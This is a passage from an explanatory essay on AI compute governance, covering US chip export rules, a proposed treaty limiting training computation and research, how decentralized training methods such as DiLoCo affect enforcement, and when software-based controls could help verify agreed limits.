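At an MFU of 40%, 760 H100s would need about 95 days to do as much computation as Marin's finished run, and more than ten years to reach 10²⁶ FLOP. The rule therefore targets companies trying to compete at the frontier and still allows projects of Marin's size.

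Sites that operate as one system count towards the same limit, and a later change of customer can also require a licence. An earlier rule, from January 2026, required buyers in China to vet their own users and guard against unauthorized remote access, according to Morgan Lewis' *BIS Revises Export Review Policy for Advanced AI Chips Destined for China* (2026).

These rules can fail if a seller doesn't know who the real customer is, or if the customer can get chips that US law doesn't reach. They also depend on where a customer's owner is based, not on what the customer trains, so they don't cover an American company planning a reckless training run.

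### A treaty that restricts research

The treaty proposed by Scher and colleagues would go much further than any current law. Besides the ban on training above 10²⁴ FLOP, it would ban fine-tuning above 10²³ FLOP and require monitoring of training runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP and registration of any cluster with more computing power than 16 H100s. It would also restrict research into better training methods.

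A fixed limit on computation weakens as training methods improve. Suppose the computation needed to reach a given result falls by two-thirds each year. After three years, a run at the treaty's limit would produce a model that would take 2.7 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train with today's methods, slightly more than Epoch AI's estimate of the computation used to train GPT-4.

A limit on research would be very hard to enforce. The NanoGPT speedrun needs only eight H100s, half the proposed registration limit, yet it helped to develop Muon. Inspectors can't find research on this scale by looking for large data centres. They would have to watch researchers, and Sastry and colleagues point out that civil liberties rightly limit how far a government can control people's knowledge and work. A ban would also have to define clearly which research it covers, since faster matrix multiplication helps people who model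 the weather too.

The restriction might slow publication and discourage large companies from investing in new methods if nearly every country with strong AI researchers joined. Research could move to any major country that didn't join.

### Training across distant sites

Controls on chips work best when training needs a large cluster in one place. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) explains why it usually does. At a typical home upload speed of 60 million bits per second, exchanging one full set of gradients for DeepSeek-V3's 671 billion parameters would take about eight days. Training the model requires about 235,000 such exchanges, which would take about 5,000 years.

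DiLoCo, which Google DeepMind researchers introduced in 2023, makes the exchanges much rarer. Each site starts with the same parameters and trains alone for up to 500 steps. The sites then average their total changes, update the shared model and start again. Exchanging every 500 steps would reduce the 5,000 years to 10, and sending 8-bit instead of 32-bit numbers would reduce the 10 years to two and a half. Newer versions save more time by sending only the most important changes and continuing to train during the exchange.

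Training across several sites somewhat reduces the model's quality, because the sites' copies drift apart while they are trained separately. Going from one site to eight is about equivalent to losing a third of the computation. Epoch AI estimates, by rough extrapolation, that a run across 10,000 sites would need six times as much computation as one in a single cluster.

Prime Intellect used DiLoCo to train INTELLECT-1, a 10-billion-parameter model, on 1 trillion tokens. The training sites typically worked alone for 38 minutes and then exchanged results for 7 minutes. For INTELLECT-2, the company spread reinforcement learning over more than 800 machines. Reinforcement learning is easier to distribute than pretraining because most machines only need to download the latest weights, attempt tasks and send back the text. But the company trained INTELLECT-3, a larger successor, in one cluster.

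Covenant-72B, announced in March 2026, appears to be the largest finished model of this kind by parameter count. Its developers trained 72 billion parameters on about 1.1 trillion tokens. By the rule of six, that took about 4.8 × 10²³ FLOP, about a fifth of Marin's run and a twentieth of the European threshold. It may not be the largest by computation, because Epoch AI's range for earlier runs extends to 6 × 10²³ FLOP. *ImportAI 449* describes about 20 participants with eight B200 chips each, and compares the result to a good model from 2023 or 2024.

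BlockEden.xyz's *Bittensor's SN3 Bets the Network on a Trillion-Parameter Training Run* (2026) reports plans for a much larger run on the same network, which pays participants in cryptocurrency. By early December, no finished model from that run appeared to be public.

Epoch AI concludes that decentralized projects are unlikely to match the computation of frontier training runs this decade. It found that the computation used in decentralized training runs had grown about 20-fold a year since 2020, compared with fivefold at the frontier, but that the largest were still about 1,000 times smaller than the largest centralized runs. It expects the supply of chips to become the main obstacle. Folding@home, the largest volunteer computing project so far, could at its peak have done about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP in 100 days, twice the European threshold. A network with as much hardware as Bitcoin could do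 far more, but somebody would have to pay for it.

They could make lower thresholds harder to enforce much sooner. Rahman estimates that a well-funded developer could exceed even the European threshold using scattered hardware, at considerable extra cost. The suggested responses mostly concern hardware and people. They include tracking chips, examining companies' accounts, protecting whistleblowers and registering clusters by memory as well as speed. Each Covenant participant had eight B200s, equivalent to about 18 H100s, so even these clusters would have had to be registered under the treaty that Scher and colleagues propose.

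Banning the software would be a bad answer because large companies have ordinary uses for it. *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (Douillard, Rush and colleagues, 2026) presents a version of such software from Google that keeps training when some hardware fails. Transformer's *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare* notes how hard it is to get five gigawatts of power in one place. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* works through a 10-gigawatt run spread over a dozen sites, though data centres that large would still be easy to find.

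### When would software measures be worth having?

Controls in training software are most promising when laboratories or governments have agreed to a limit and want to show each other they are keeping to it. Both sides have a reason to cooperate, so it matters less that one could cheat by editing the code. An open framework helps because both sides can read it, run it and agree on what its records mean.

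Such an agreement would still need a count of chips. A laboratory that declared a cluster of 10,000 H100s could do about 1.25 × 10²⁶ FLOP in a year at an MFU of 40%. If it could account for 1.2 × 10²⁶, only about 5 × 10²⁴ would be unaccounted for, enough for a run like Marin's but not for a frontier run. The laboratory could hide more by claiming that its chips ran less efficiently than they did. Inspectors could test that claim by running the same open framework on the same chips, or by comparing the laboratory's figures with published speeds such as Olmo-core's.

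The case for compulsory limits on software is much weaker. Anyone who can afford a dangerous training run can probably afford to write a framework, as Marin's ten-person team did for the hardest part of its own system. Downloading PyTorch doesn't make a small group dangerous if it can't afford the chips. Limits would most hurt people who depend on free software and publish their work, including the researchers who used GPT-NeoX to test whether filtering can keep dangerous knowledge out of a model.
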